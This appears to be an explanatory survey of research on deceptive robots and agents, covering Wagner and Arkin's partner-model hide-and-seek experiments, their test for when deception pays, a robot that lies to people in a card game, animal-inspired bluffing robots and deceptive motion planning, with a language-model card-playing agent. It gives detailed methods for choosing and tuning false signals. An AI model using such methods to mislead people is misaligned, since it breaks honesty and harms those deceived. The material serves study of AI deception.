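# Robots and multi-agent learners that deceive by modelling their partner, compared with equilibrium solvers

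## What a partner model is and what counts as deception

A robot or program deceives another agent when it sends signals that lead that agent to a wrong conclusion and benefit the sender. Some deceptive agents use a model of what the other agent can sense, what it believes, and how it gets from evidence to action. Others have learned or evolved their signals without such a model. Programs that compute optimal play in games like poker also bluff, because optimal play includes bluffing. The behaviour can look the same in all these cases, which raises the question of what a model of the other agent adds, what resources it requires, and whether deception needs one.

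### The three corridors

In *Acting Deceptively*, the roboticists Wagner and Arkin define their terms with an example. A robot at a military base must hide from an attacker, who can search only one of three corridors. The robot is the deceiver and the attacker is the mark. Before the search begins, the robot can leave muddy tracks up to the centre corridor and then hide in the left one. The tracks are a false signal, an action or message that points the mark towards a wrong conclusion.

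An outcome matrix lists what each side gains or loses for every pair of actions. Wagner and Arkin chose the values 10 and −10 arbitrarily, and only the pattern of gains and losses matters.

| | Robot hides left | Robot hides centre | Robot hides right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker searches left | seeker +10, robot −10 | seeker −10, robot +10 | seeker −10, robot +10 |
| Seeker searches centre | seeker −10, robot +10 | seeker +10, robot −10 | seeker −10, robot +10 |
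| Seeker searches right | seeker −10, robot +10 | seeker −10, robot +10 | seeker +10, robot −10 |

Once the robot has picked the left corridor, only the left-hand column describes the real situation. Only the robot knows this. The muddy tracks should persuade the seeker that it faces the middle column, in which searching the centre has a payoff of 10. Wagner and Arkin distinguish the true matrix from the induced matrix, which is the one the deceiver wants the mark to believe.

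A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. If the seeker thinks the robot is in a certain corridor with probability *p*, it expects to earn 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 from searching there, so it should search the corridor where it thinks the robot is most likely to be. Without any evidence, *p* is one third for each corridor, and the seeker expects to lose 3.3 whichever one it searches. If the tracks raise its estimate for the centre to 0.8, it expects to gain 6 by searching there, but it finds the corridor empty and loses 10.

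A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. No fixed pair of corridors is an equilibrium, because either the robot would do better hiding elsewhere or the seeker would do better looking elsewhere. So in equilibrium both choose at random.

### What a partner model contains

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of methods for building such models, broadly defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goal, its plan or its general type of behaviour. Wagner and Arkin's partner model is more specific. It contains features for recognising the partner, a list of the partner's possible actions, and a utility function that gives the partner's outcome for each pair of actions. For the corridor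 scene, they add a Bayesian network (a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities), which the robot uses to estimate which corridor the seeker will choose after noticing a heat signature, a sound or a set of tracks.

The deceiver needs each of these parts of the model. Wagner and Arkin break a deceptive act into five steps: the deceiver selects a false signal and transmits it, and the mark receives it, interprets it and chooses an action based on it. The deceiver controls only the first two steps. A seeker that navigates by infrared won't detect muddy tracks, so the deceiver needs to know the mark's senses. A seeker that sees the tracks but assumes every obvious trail is bait will avoid the centre corridor, and the deceiver can foresee this only if it knows what the mark believes and how it makes inferences. Even a seeker that believes the tracks may have orders to clear the left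 corridor first, so the deceiver also needs to know the mark's options and utilities.

All this knowledge is hard to acquire. Albrecht and Stone point out that even the simple approach of treating the other agent as a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed list of internal states) and learning its structure from observation is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Approximate versions are just as hard. When methods infer an agent's plan from its actions, the number of candidate plans often grows exponentially. Many early methods also assumed that the other agent's behaviour stays fixed, which is risky with a seeker that may have met false trails before.

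### One opponent or any opponent

A model of one individual differs from an assumption about players in general. For a long time the dominant method in games such as chess was minimax, in which a program optimises its moves against a worst-case opponent that never errs. It makes this same assumption about every opponent. Albrecht and Stone describe how researchers came to see that real players have biases and limited computing power, and that a program that takes these weaknesses into account can do better than minimax. In fictitious play, an early technique from 1951, each player tallies the other's past actions and treats their frequencies as the other's strategy.

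Suppose that over many rounds a seeker has searched the left corridor 60 per cent of the time, the centre 30 per cent and the right 10 per cent. A robot that keeps a tally will hide on the right and earn 8 per round on average. But if the seeker notices the habit and starts going right, that robot loses 10 every round. A robot that picks corridors at random, with equal odds, earns 3.3 per round on average against any seeker. Modelling the individual opponent can therefore earn more, but it also risks larger losses. An equilibrium solver, a program that computes or approximates equilibrium play and does not fit itself to the individual opponent, gives up the extra gain for safety.

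### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) adds that this reasoning is usually recursive: one agent reasons about another that is reasoning about it. Researchers number the levels of recursion. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, start at −1, and their scheme also applies to the corridors. A robot at level −1 goes to its hiding place without considering that it might be followed. A seeker at level 0 assumes it is dealing with such a robot and trusts the tracks. A robot at level 1 foresees this and lays a false trail, and a seeker at level 2 expects false trails and discounts them. In strictly nested models like this one, each agent models only the level just below its own. The numbering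 varies between authors, so "first-order" theory of mind in one paper may be level 0 in another.

### Three definitions of deception

Whether deception requires a partner model depends partly on how deception is defined. Wagner and Arkin use a definition from biology, given by Bond and Robinson in 1988, in which deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. This definition is functional, meaning that it sets no condition on what goes on inside the sender, so it covers a camouflaged grasshopper as well as a human swindler.

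The functional approach is also used in research on AI systems. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the signaller's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the signaller. They want to avoid any claim about a model's intentions, but their wording still implies that the signaller has a belief, which Bond and Robinson did not require of the grasshopper.

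The economists Ettinger and Jehiel (2010) focus on the mark's reasoning in *A Theory of Deception*. Their working paper, *Towards a theory of deception*, defines deception as choosing actions that induce erroneous inferences in order to take advantage of them. In their theory, marks have correct but coarse knowledge of other players, averaged over groups of situations. For example, a seeker might know that tracks on the base lead to whoever made them nine times out of ten, which can be true across all vehicles but badly wrong for robots in hiding.

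An intentional definition requires the deceiver to aim at causing a false belief. The traditional version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, adds that the deceiver must know or believe that the belief is false. The deceiver need not state anything. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Leaving misleading muddy tracks would also count.

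The functional and intentional definitions classify two kinds of case differently. Suppose a robot's tyres, through a quirk of design, fling mud towards the neighbouring corridor and repeatedly send seekers the wrong way. The robot deceives them under Bond and Robinson's functional definition, but not under the traditional intentional one, because nothing in the robot aims at causing a false belief. Now suppose a robot lays a trail to mislead a seeker, but the seeker does not look down. The functional definition can still count this as deception, because trails of that kind tend to benefit the robot that makes them. Under the traditional definition the robot has only tried to deceive, because deception requires actually causing a false belief.

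In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Sobel (2019) defines deception, but not lying, in terms of the sender's model of the receiver. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false, so one can recognise it without knowing how anybody will interpret it. The sender deceives if, according to its model of how the receiver interprets messages, the message leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. Sobel shows that deception can arise in equilibrium when the sender has private information. In that case, the sender only has to know how a player in that equilibrium would interpret the message, and need not have studied the particular receiver.

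### Where a partner model can sit

Several of the agents in this field are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more total reward. A hiding robot trained on the values in the corridor matrix might learn to drag mud to the centre corridor merely because rounds with mud there had earned high rewards. Alon and colleagues call this model-free deception, in contrast to model-based deception, in which the agent targets the other agent's inferences.

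The most direct way to use a partner model is in the procedure that picks the action. Wagner and Arkin's robot predicts how each of its possible false signals would affect the mark, then uses the one that comes closest to producing the desired induced matrix. Alon and colleagues' simulated buyer similarly predicts what price a seller would set after each possible purchase. If the model of the mark changes, the next action can change without retraining.

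A partner model can also be used only during training, to shape the reward. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents for a hidden-role game, in which players do not know who is on which side. During training, a separate module estimated how each action would shift the other players' beliefs about an agent's role, and the deceptive agents earned a bonus for shifting those beliefs away from the truth. The researchers discarded the module after training, so the finished agent has no partner model to apply to a new opponent, and the module's influence remains only in the learned policy.

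When the agent is a language model, its partner model can be text. *Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) prompts GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to play card games with hidden cards. GPT-4 is told to describe the opponent's habits from earlier games and to put probabilities on the opponent's cards. It is also told to take the opponent's side and infer what the opponent believes about GPT-4's style of play. The agent needs no training for this, and a researcher can read the resulting partner model, but the agent's next bet may not follow from what it wrote.

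Finally, a system may have no partner model at all. Alon and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that improved by playing against itself and learned ruses without an explicit model of its opponent. They add that model-free systems are sometimes easy to trick. Equilibrium solvers also lack a partner model, since they represent the game's rules and payoffs but not the particular opponent.

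Camouflage seems to refute Wagner and Arkin's central thesis that a deceiver must have specific knowledge of its mark. They answer that the grasshopper's knowledge can be tacit, since its colouring suits its predators' eyes even though the insect represents nothing about them. But if any fit between a signal and the mark's senses counts as knowledge, then every successful deceiver has knowledge of its mark, and no experiment could show otherwise. The thesis can be tested for explicit models, because a researcher can vary how much information a robot has about the seeker and count how often the seeker picks the wrong corridor.

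## A robot that decides when to deceive and chooses its false trail

In 2011, Wagner and Arkin tested a robot that uses a model of its partner to make two decisions. It first decides whether the situation calls for deception, using a procedure they first published in 2009. If it does, the robot then chooses a false signal.

### When deception can pay

Some robots, such as those on covert operations, might deceive all the time, and many others should never do so. Wagner and Arkin wanted a robot that deceives occasionally, which must therefore recognise when to do so. They used interdependence theory, which Kelley and Thibaut set out in 1978. This theory from social psychology holds that people adjust their behaviour to the pattern of rewards and costs they perceive in a situation. It describes these patterns with the same outcome matrices as game theory and gives each matrix a position in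 a four-dimensional space.

Wagner and Arkin use two of the dimensions, interdependence and correspondence. Interdependence is how much each party's outcomes depend on the other's actions. Correspondence is how much the two parties' outcomes agree, so it is high for teammates and low for opponents.

They derive their conditions for deception from Bond and Robinson's definition of it as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. If the two parties' interests matched, a true signal would be expected to help both, so using a false one implies that their interests conflict. A signal can benefit the sender only if the sender's outcome depends on what the receiver does, so a robot that gains nothing by staying hidden has no reason to lay a false trail.

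The robot combines its model of itself with its model of its partner to form an outcome matrix, then calculates the matrix's position in the interdependence space. The situation warrants deception if interdependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below −0.33, thresholds set by Wagner and Arkin. "Warrants" here means that deception could benefit the robot, not that it is morally justified. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because it still needs a false signal that would influence the mark in the robot's favour.

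The coordinates come from an algorithm in the authors' earlier work. In the paper's examples, the printed value for correspondence matches the correlation between the two parties' outcomes across the cells of the matrix. The printed value for interdependence matches the share of the variation in a party's outcomes that its own choice alone does not explain.

The prisoner's dilemma passes the test on both correlation and interdependence. In Wagner and Arkin's version, each party earns 8 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns 0 and the other earns 12. The average is 6, and the parties' deviations from it in the four cells are (2, 2), (6, −6), (−6, 6) and (−2, −2). The correlation is therefore (4 − 36 − 36 + 4) / 80 = −0.8. A party averages 4 if it cooperates and 8 if it refuses, so its own choice moves its average outcome 2 either side of 6. This accounts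 for 4 of the total variance of 20, leaving an interdependence of 0.8.

The same calculation gives the three-corridor case the most extreme values on both measures. Correspondence is −1 because the robot's outcomes are the exact opposite of the seeker's. Interdependence is 1 because the robot's outcomes average 3.3 over the seeker's three possible searches whichever corridor the robot picks, so its own choice alone accounts for none of the variation in its outcomes.

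### Five test cases

Wagner and Arkin applied the procedure to five standard situations and compared the verdicts with their sense of when people deceive.

| Situation | Both cooperate | Only one refuses (refuser, other) | Both refuse | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deception warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 12, 12 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive | 6, 6 | 12, 0 | 6, 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
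| Trust | 12, 12 | 8, 0 | 4, 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8, 8 | 12, 0 | 4, 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 8, 8 | 12, 4 | 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No |

Most of the verdicts are plausible. Teammates rarely deceive each other, competitors often do, and poker depends on deception. The paper's example of a Trust situation is lending a friend money, where both sides do best if both cooperate. Its examples of the prisoner's dilemma are military and police encounters.

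In explaining their verdict on the Cooperative situation, Wagner and Arkin write that its interdependence is below the threshold of 0.49, but their table gives 0.5. The verdict still follows, because the situation's correspondence of 1.0 fails the other condition. The Competitive situation also has an interdependence of 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5 the procedure would have rejected the clearest case of conflict in the table.

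In Chicken, each side chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and both do badly if both take the risk. Chicken has the same printed coordinates as Trust, and their correspondence of 0.2 fails the test, yet the table has "No" for Trust and "Yes/No" for Chicken. Wagner and Arkin explain that the answer for Chicken depends on how much more the risky action can earn than the safe one. That is true of Chicken games in general, but the answer for the matrix in the table is no. If a lone risk-taker earned 16 instead of 12, and the other side 1 instead of 4, the correlation would drop to about −0.37 and the game would pass.

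Five cases chosen by the people who set the thresholds can't show that the procedure matches human judgement. Wagner and Arkin call the comparison preliminary and say that confirming the match would take psychological experiments.

### A thousand random matrices

They also tested how much a robot gains by recognising these situations, using 1,000 outcome matrices with random values and two unnamed actions for each side. In the control condition, the deceiver and the mark each chose the action that maximised their own outcome. In the other conditions, the deceiver first ran the procedure. If the matrix warranted deception, the deceiver produced an induced matrix for the mark but chose its own action from the true one. The mark used the induced matrix every time in one condition and 80 per cent of the time in another.

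Only 191 of the matrices (19.1 per cent) warranted deception. The deceiver's average outcome was still significantly higher than in the control condition (p < 0.01), even when deception worked only 80 per cent of the time. The agents behaved identically in the remaining matrices, so the whole gain came from those 191.

Wagner and Arkin concede that their result may look trivial, because they define deception as benefiting the deceiver. They argue that nobody knew how large the benefit was or how quickly it would shrink when some deceptions failed. The simulation addresses those questions, but the 19.1 per cent depends on the thresholds and on how they drew the random values. The program also gave the induced matrix directly to the mark, so no agent had to find a signal that would produce it or predict how the mark would read that signal. A partner model should matter most in this part of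 the task.

### Building the induced matrix

The robot starts choosing a signal once it has found that deception is warranted. Suppose again that it has picked the left corridor.

The program finds which of the seeker's actions would be worst for the robot, in this case searching left. It subtracts one constant from the seeker's outcome for that action and adds another to the seeker's outcomes for all the other actions. Both constants were 20 in the hide-and-seek experiments, so the seeker's outcome for searching left falls from 10 to −10, and its outcome for searching the centre or the right rises from −10 to 10.

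This induced matrix serves only as a target and doesn't correspond to any real hiding place, because the robot can't be in two corridors at once. Larger constants would make the target more extreme, but Wagner and Arkin note that the robot's available signals limit how extreme a useful target can be.

For each possible false signal, the program then predicts how the seeker's view of its own outcomes would change and compares the predicted matrix with the target. It selects the signal that gives the closest match, and the robot sends it, by laying tracks, before the seeker chooses. The robot acts on the true matrix, while the seeker acts on the matrix it has formed, which may differ from the robot's prediction.

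Wagner and Arkin first compared two matrices by measuring the Euclidean distance between them, counting every cell equally. But a difference between two cells matters only if it could change what the seeker does, so they then averaged the seeker's outcomes for each of its actions across the possible hiding places and measured the distance between the averages.

### Predicting how the seeker reads a signal

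The robot predicts the effect of a signal using the Bayesian network mentioned earlier. One variable stands for the corridor where the robot is hiding, which the seeker can't observe. Three others stand for the corridors where the seeker detects a heat signature, a sound and a set of tracks, with one variable for each kind of sign. The hiding place causes the signs, and the seeker reasons backwards from the signs to the hiding place.

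In the worked example, all three signs are in the right corridor. The network gives a probability of 0.931 that the seeker will think the robot is hiding there, and 0.0345 for each of the other two corridors. Wagner and Arkin do not print the probabilities behind this result, but it can be reproduced by assuming that the corridors start out equally likely and that each sign appears in the true corridor with probability 0.6 and in each of the others with probability 0.2. Three signs on the right then have a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216 if the robot is there and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it is in either of the other corridors. Dividing 0.216 by the sum for all three corridors, 0.232, gives 0.931. Under the same assumptions, one sign would give 0.6 and two matching signs would give 0.82.

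The program multiplies the seeker's original outcomes by these probabilities. For a search to the right, the products are about 9.3 if the robot is there and −0.3 for each of the other cases. They add up to 8.6, which matches the formula 20*p* − 10 from the corridor example. The total for searching either left or centre is −9.3.

Averaged over the three hiding places, the predicted outcomes are −3.1 for searching left, −3.1 for the centre and 2.9 for the right. The target for a robot hiding on the left is −10, 10 and 10, a distance of about 16.4 from the predicted outcomes. If the three signs were in the left corridor instead, the distance would be about 22.6. The program chooses the smaller distance, so it signals the right corridor rather than the left, though the centre would do equally well.

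Wagner and Arkin say that predicting how information will change someone's beliefs is arguably the hardest step in deception between people. Their solution relies on the strong assumption that the robot and the seeker understand the signs in the same way. The network is in effect the robot's own method of interpreting tracks, attributed to the seeker. Wagner and Arkin recognize that each side could reason about the other endlessly, but their program stops at level 1 in Alon and colleagues' numbering.

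### Eight kinds of seeker

The main experiment tested whether a robot deceives better when it knows more about the robot it is trying to fool. It used MissionLab, a robot simulator, to simulate an environment with three corridors. Seekers could have any combination of infrared, hearing and vision sensors, or none, which makes eight types. The hider could place one kind of false signal in a corridor of its choice. Infrared sensors could detect a false heat signature, hearing sensors a sound, and vision sensors a set of tracks.

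At the start of each run, the program picked a type of seeker at random. The hider didn't know which type it faced, but could ask up to three questions, one about each sensor, in random order, and the seeker always answered truthfully. The questions stood in for what a real robot might learn by noticing a camera or microphone on its opponent. Wagner and Arkin considered that kind of observation far beyond the scope of their work. The hider then chose a corridor and a signal, and the deception succeeded if the seeker searched the wrong corridor. Wagner and Arkin report 30 runs for each number of questions.

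The success rate rose from 78 per cent with no questions to 95 per cent with three. A seeker with no sensors went to the wrong corridor about 66 per cent of the time, as expected from random choice. Seekers with one sensor were significantly easier to deceive than those with none, and a second sensor made no further significant difference.

We can calculate how much of this follows from the design if we assume that the eight types are equally common and that a seeker always follows a false signal it can detect and otherwise picks a corridor at random. A random pick is wrong two times out of three.

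With no questions, the hider has to guess which signal to use. Half of all seekers have the matching sensor, so the expected success rate is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6, or about 83 per cent. With one question, the hider hears "yes" half the time, and is then certain to succeed. Otherwise it tries one of the other signals, with the same 5/6 chance of success. The expected success rate rises to 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/6 = 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

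With two questions, the hider finds a usable sensor three times out of four. If both answers are "no", it uses the remaining signal, which again succeeds 5/6 of the time, for a total success rate of 23/24, or about 96 per cent. A third question doesn't raise this rate, because the hider has only one signal left to try whatever the answer. The remaining failures are seekers with no sensors, which no signal can influence.

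The reported 95 per cent is very close to this prediction, and the 78 per cent is somewhat below it. The experiment therefore confirms that the program uses what it learns about a seeker's sensors. It couldn't have shown much more, because the simulated seekers differed only in their sensors.

The calculation also gives a rough measure of how much the partner model helps in this game. A robot that sends no signal escapes 67 per cent of the time. Sending a false signal without knowing anything about the individual seeker raises this to 83 per cent, and knowing the seeker's sensors raises it to 96 per cent. The last gain depends on the rule that the hider may use only one kind of signal. If it could leave heat, sound and tracks together in the same wrong corridor, as in the worked example of the Bayesian network, it would deceive every seeker with at least one sensor and reach 96 per cent without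 knowing which sensors the seeker had. Knowing the sensors helps because it saves the robot from having to send every signal, so it matters most where signals are hard to produce or might give the robot away.

The number of runs is also unclear. Thirty runs can produce a success rate of 77 or 80 per cent, but not 78. With 30 runs, the margin of error on 78 per cent would be about 15 percentage points, but Wagner and Arkin give ±5, and ±3 for the 95 per cent. These margins fit about 240 runs, which would be 30 for each of the eight types. With only 30 runs per condition, the rise from 78 to 95 per cent would be weak evidence.

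### Knocking over markers

Wagner and Arkin then tried the method on physical robots to see how well it worked with noisy sensors and inaccurate movement. Both the hider and the seeker were WowWee Rovios, small wheeled robots with a webcam. Blue, red and green markers stood along the routes to three hiding places. The hider usually knocked over at least one marker on its way, and the seeker could tell from the fallen markers where the hider might have gone.

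Each robot first drove to every hiding place ten times and recorded which markers fell. The table shows how often each marker went down.

| Destination | Hider's ten trips | Seeker's ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Left | blue 8, red 5, green 0 | blue 7, red 1, green 0 |
| Centre | blue 0, red 10, green 0 | blue 0, red 5, green 1 |
| Right | blue 1, red 1, green 2 | blue 0, red 0, green 2 |

If only the red marker is down, the most likely destination is the centre. A hider going left or right can therefore mislead the seeker by driving towards the centre, knocking over the red marker, and changing course once it has passed the markers. Wagner and Arkin write that the hider expects this pattern to indicate the centre with a probability of 0.94, but that figure follows from the seeker's records. The hider's own records give about 0.85. Both sets of records favour the centre, so the difference didn't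 affect the choice of signal, but it shows that the hider's model of the seeker was only approximate. The hider had learned from its own driving and assumed that the seeker would read the markers in much the same way.

The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. A seeker choosing at random would go to the wrong place in about 13 of 20 trials on average, and would have about a 30 per cent chance of doing so in 15 or more. The result is therefore weak evidence that the false signals had any effect.

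The hider deceived the seeker in 15 of 20 trials, but the breakdown is more convincing than this total. The hider produced the pattern it intended in 13 trials, and the seeker went to the wrong place in all of them. If the seeker had chosen at random, the chance of this would be about one in 200. All five failures were among the seven trials in which the hider did not produce the intended pattern.

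In two of the failures, the hider meant to knock over the red marker to signal the centre but missed all the markers. The seeker's records give a probability of about 0.53 that the hider is on the right when all the markers are standing, so a miss would have given away a hider that was actually there. In the other three failures, the hider accidentally knocked over a marker that revealed its real position. The robot chose suitable signals but could not always carry them out, and a better model of the seeker would not have helped. The trial also did not vary how much the hider knew about the seeker, so it tests whether the method works on a robot but not whether a partner model improves it.

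### Limits of the hide-and-seek experiments

Wagner and Arkin limited every encounter to a single round, so neither robot could adjust its model of the other from experience. They did this to avoid a contest between learning algorithms. They also used no control algorithm, because a significant improvement over one might only show that the control was weak. A high success rate may also reflect a gullible seeker more than a skilful deceiver. They used several types of seeker to reduce this problem, but the types differed in what they could sense, and none was suspicious.

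The seeker never models the hider, and the authors say they did not explore what would happen if it did. A seeker that distrusts tracks could defeat the hider without better sensors. In *Robots that Need to Mislead*, Arkin writes that robots would need far more sophisticated mental models of the mark to keep up a deception beyond a single encounter.

The researchers also supplied much of the robot's knowledge, including the seeker's possible actions and outcomes and, in the simulation, a fixed set of false signals. How a robot could learn to act deceitfully remained an open question. In *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin describes the partner modelling in this work as a "simplistic view (currently) of theory of mind". He also recalls that the public reaction was much stronger than the paper's modest claims. *Time* magazine listed the work among the top 50 inventions of 2010, and a writer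 in *New York* magazine accused the researchers of hubris.

### Robots that tell lies

In the corridor experiments, the robot used its partner model to help decide which false signal to send. Wagner's *Lies and Deception* applies the same framework to spoken lies, where a robot can also use a partner model to help decide whether to lie at all. Wagner calls a lie deceptive if it benefits the liar and leaves the other person worse off. He describes kinds of lie by their outcome matrices. A polite lie benefits both sides, a white lie benefits the listener and makes little difference to the liar, and a bluff benefits the liar but leaves the listener worse off.

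Wagner tested these ideas with a NAO, a small humanoid robot that can recognise speech and talk. The robot looked at a playing card, a person guessed whether it was red or black, and the robot announced the colour without showing the card. Points depended on whether the person believed the guess was right. If so, both gained in the cooperative version, but in the competitive version the person gained and the robot lost.

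The robot also had a disposition. An egoistic robot tried to maximise its own points, and an altruistic one tried to maximise the person's. In 20 rounds of each combination of game and disposition, the robot behaved as the framework predicted. In the cooperative game, it lied after every wrong guess and told the truth after every right one, whatever its disposition. In the competitive game, the altruistic robot did the same, but the egoistic robot lied after every right guess.

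One set of scores in the chapter doesn't fit this behaviour. For the altruistic robot in the competitive game, the chapter lists an average of −10 points for the person and 10 for the robot, but under the game's rules the robot's lies should have gained points for the person and lost them for the robot.

In the cooperative card game, the robot and the person have perfectly matching interests, yet the robot does better by lying after a wrong guess, because the points depend on what the person believes and not on the card. This complicates Wagner and Arkin's test for when to deceive, which they based on the reasoning that parties with matching interests would do better with true signals. Low correspondence between interests may identify situations that favour deception at the mark's expense, but it will miss false statements that benefit both sides.

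So far the robot had chosen whichever announcement earned more points, without a concept of lying or any need to model a particular person. Wagner then added a rule that let the person challenge the announcement. The robot lost 20 points if the person challenged a lie and gained 30 if the person challenged a true announcement. It now had to estimate how likely each person was to challenge it.

The people in this experiment wore either an orange prisoner's uniform or a green doctor's uniform. Those in orange challenged the robot with a probability of 0.8 and those in green with a probability of 0.2, on a schedule that Wagner had fixed in advance. The robot started without these probabilities. It played six rounds with each of four people, who always guessed correctly, so it had to choose between admitting that the guess was right and lying.

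Wagner compared three versions of the robot. One assumed that everyone would challenge half the time. Another learned about each person separately and started again with the next. The most elaborate version also grouped the people it had met by their behaviour and linked the groups to the colour of their uniforms. It could then predict a stranger's behaviour from the uniform alone, which Wagner calls a stereotype.

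| Version of the robot | Lied to people likely to challenge | Lied to people unlikely to challenge | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned about individuals and used stereotypes | 25% | 92% | −160 |
| Learned about individuals only | 50% | 92% | −220 |
| Assumed a 50% chance of a challenge | 100% | 100% | −240 |

If the robot loses 10 points by telling the truth, gains 10 from an unchallenged lie and loses 20 in all from a challenged one, lying gives a better expected score whenever the chance of a challenge is below two thirds. The simplest version always assumes a chance of one half, so with these payoffs it always lies. The other versions learned to be more honest with people in orange, and the version with stereotypes could do so from its first round with a new person.

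The scores are weak evidence, because each version played only 24 rounds and a single round could account for the 20 points between the lower two scores. Wagner presents his experiments as a proof of concept. Still, unlike the hider in the corridors, this robot learned its partner model from experience. The model covers less than the hider's, because it predicts whether a person will challenge an announcement but not what that person believes about the card.

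### Squirrels and babblers

Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology also built deceptive robots that copy animal behaviour. *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot* (Shim and Arkin, 2012) describes one based on tree squirrels. A squirrel normally patrols the places where it has stored food. When a potential thief is nearby, it also visits empty sites, apparently to draw attention away from the real ones.

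The simulated robot collects items and stores them in several places, called caches. It then moves between the caches, visiting those with more items more often. If three caches hold ten, one and one items, a robot at one of the small caches goes to the large one next about 90 per cent of the time. It guards each cache for one second per item. Once it detects a competitor, it patrols empty sites instead, choosing each with equal probability.

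The competitor wanders until it finds the squirrel robot, then measures how long the robot stays in one spot. If the robot stays longer than a set threshold, the competitor concludes that the spot is a cache and goes there to steal. Shim and Arkin ran the simulation 30 times with the false patrols and 30 times without, and measured how long the competitor took to find a real cache. Arkin reports that the deception delayed the discovery. A longer paper, *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* by Shim and Arkin, extended the work to experiments with real robots.

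The squirrel robot has no partner model. It reacts to a competitor's presence but doesn't represent how the competitor uses waiting times to find food. The researchers designed both robots, and they, not the squirrel robot, knew that a long stop at an empty site would be misleading. If a competitor ignored waiting times and followed the smell of food, for example, the squirrel robot would continue its false patrols and couldn't work out why they had stopped helping.

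Davis (2012), in *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, studied bluffing about strength by simulating Arabian babblers, birds of the Israeli desert that gather in a mob to drive off larger predators. A weak bird that joins makes the mob look stronger than it is, but is easy to catch if the predator attacks. Biologists have long debated whether such false signals can persist. Under the original handicap principle, signals must be honest if they handicap the signaller enough, but later work by Johnstone and Grafen allowed for some bluffing.

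In the simulations, as Arkin summarises them, bluffing was the best strategy when the extra birds brought the mob up to the minimum size needed to make the predator give up and leave without attacking. In smaller mobs, complete honesty led to the fewest deaths because the penalty for a failed bluff was high. When the researchers reduced that penalty, some bluffing could lower the death rate even if the predator attacked. The decision to bluff here depends on the size of the mob and the penalty for failure. Arkin describes the predator only as an animal that flees at a certain level of frustration, with no estimate of what it believes about the birds.

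## Robots that mislead an observer who is guessing their goal

Wagner and Arkin's hider left signs for a seeker that came later. When someone is watching a robot, its movement is itself a signal. If a robot arm starts towards the left one of two bottles, an onlooker will expect it to pick up that bottle. A robot with a model of how people infer goals from movement can use this expectation to deceive them.

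### Inferring a goal from a path

The usual model assumes that observers expect agents to move efficiently, so a goal becomes less probable as the path strays from an efficient route to it. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, used this model to plan deceptive movements, and their longer article *Deceptive robot motion* (2015) added an experiment on repeated deception. For a robot that has moved from its start S to its current position Q, they approximate the probability of a goal G as

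P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from a given point. Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities. The exponentials combine into exp(−detour), which measures how well the movement fits each goal. The detour is the extra cost of reaching G by this path instead of going there directly.

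Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and is heading for the right-hand of two doors, at (−3, 4) and (3, 4). Coordinates are in metres, so each door is 5 metres away. For simplicity, paths are judged only by their length. If the robot walks halfway to the left door, it has covered 2.5 metres and has 2.5 to go, so its detour for that door is 0. The right door is now about 4.9 metres away, so reaching it would take 7.4 metres in total, a detour of 2.4. The exponentials of the negative detours are 1 for the left door and about 0.09 for the right, so the observer gives the right door a probability of 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08.

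| Robot's position | Metres to left door | Metres to right door | Probability of right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2), halfway to the right door | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| (0, 2), straight ahead | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.50 |
| (−1.5, 2), halfway to the left door | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.08 |
| (−3, 2), wide to the left | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.01 |

The cost of the path so far is the same for both doors, so it cancels out. The observer's probabilities therefore depend only on where the robot started and where it is now, not on the route it took.

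### Exaggerated, switching and ambiguous paths

Dragan and colleagues have the robot choose the path that minimizes the probability the observer gives to its real goal, added up over the whole movement. Their program starts with the direct path and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce this total. With two goals, the resulting path is exaggerated and bends beyond the direct line to the decoy. Exaggeration works better than heading straight for the decoy because it lowers the probability of the right door from 0.08 to 0.01, as the table shows.

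A robot can also mislead the observer with a switching path, which makes first one goal and then the other seem more probable. An ambiguous path instead keeps the two probabilities as close together as possible until the robot has to commit to a goal.

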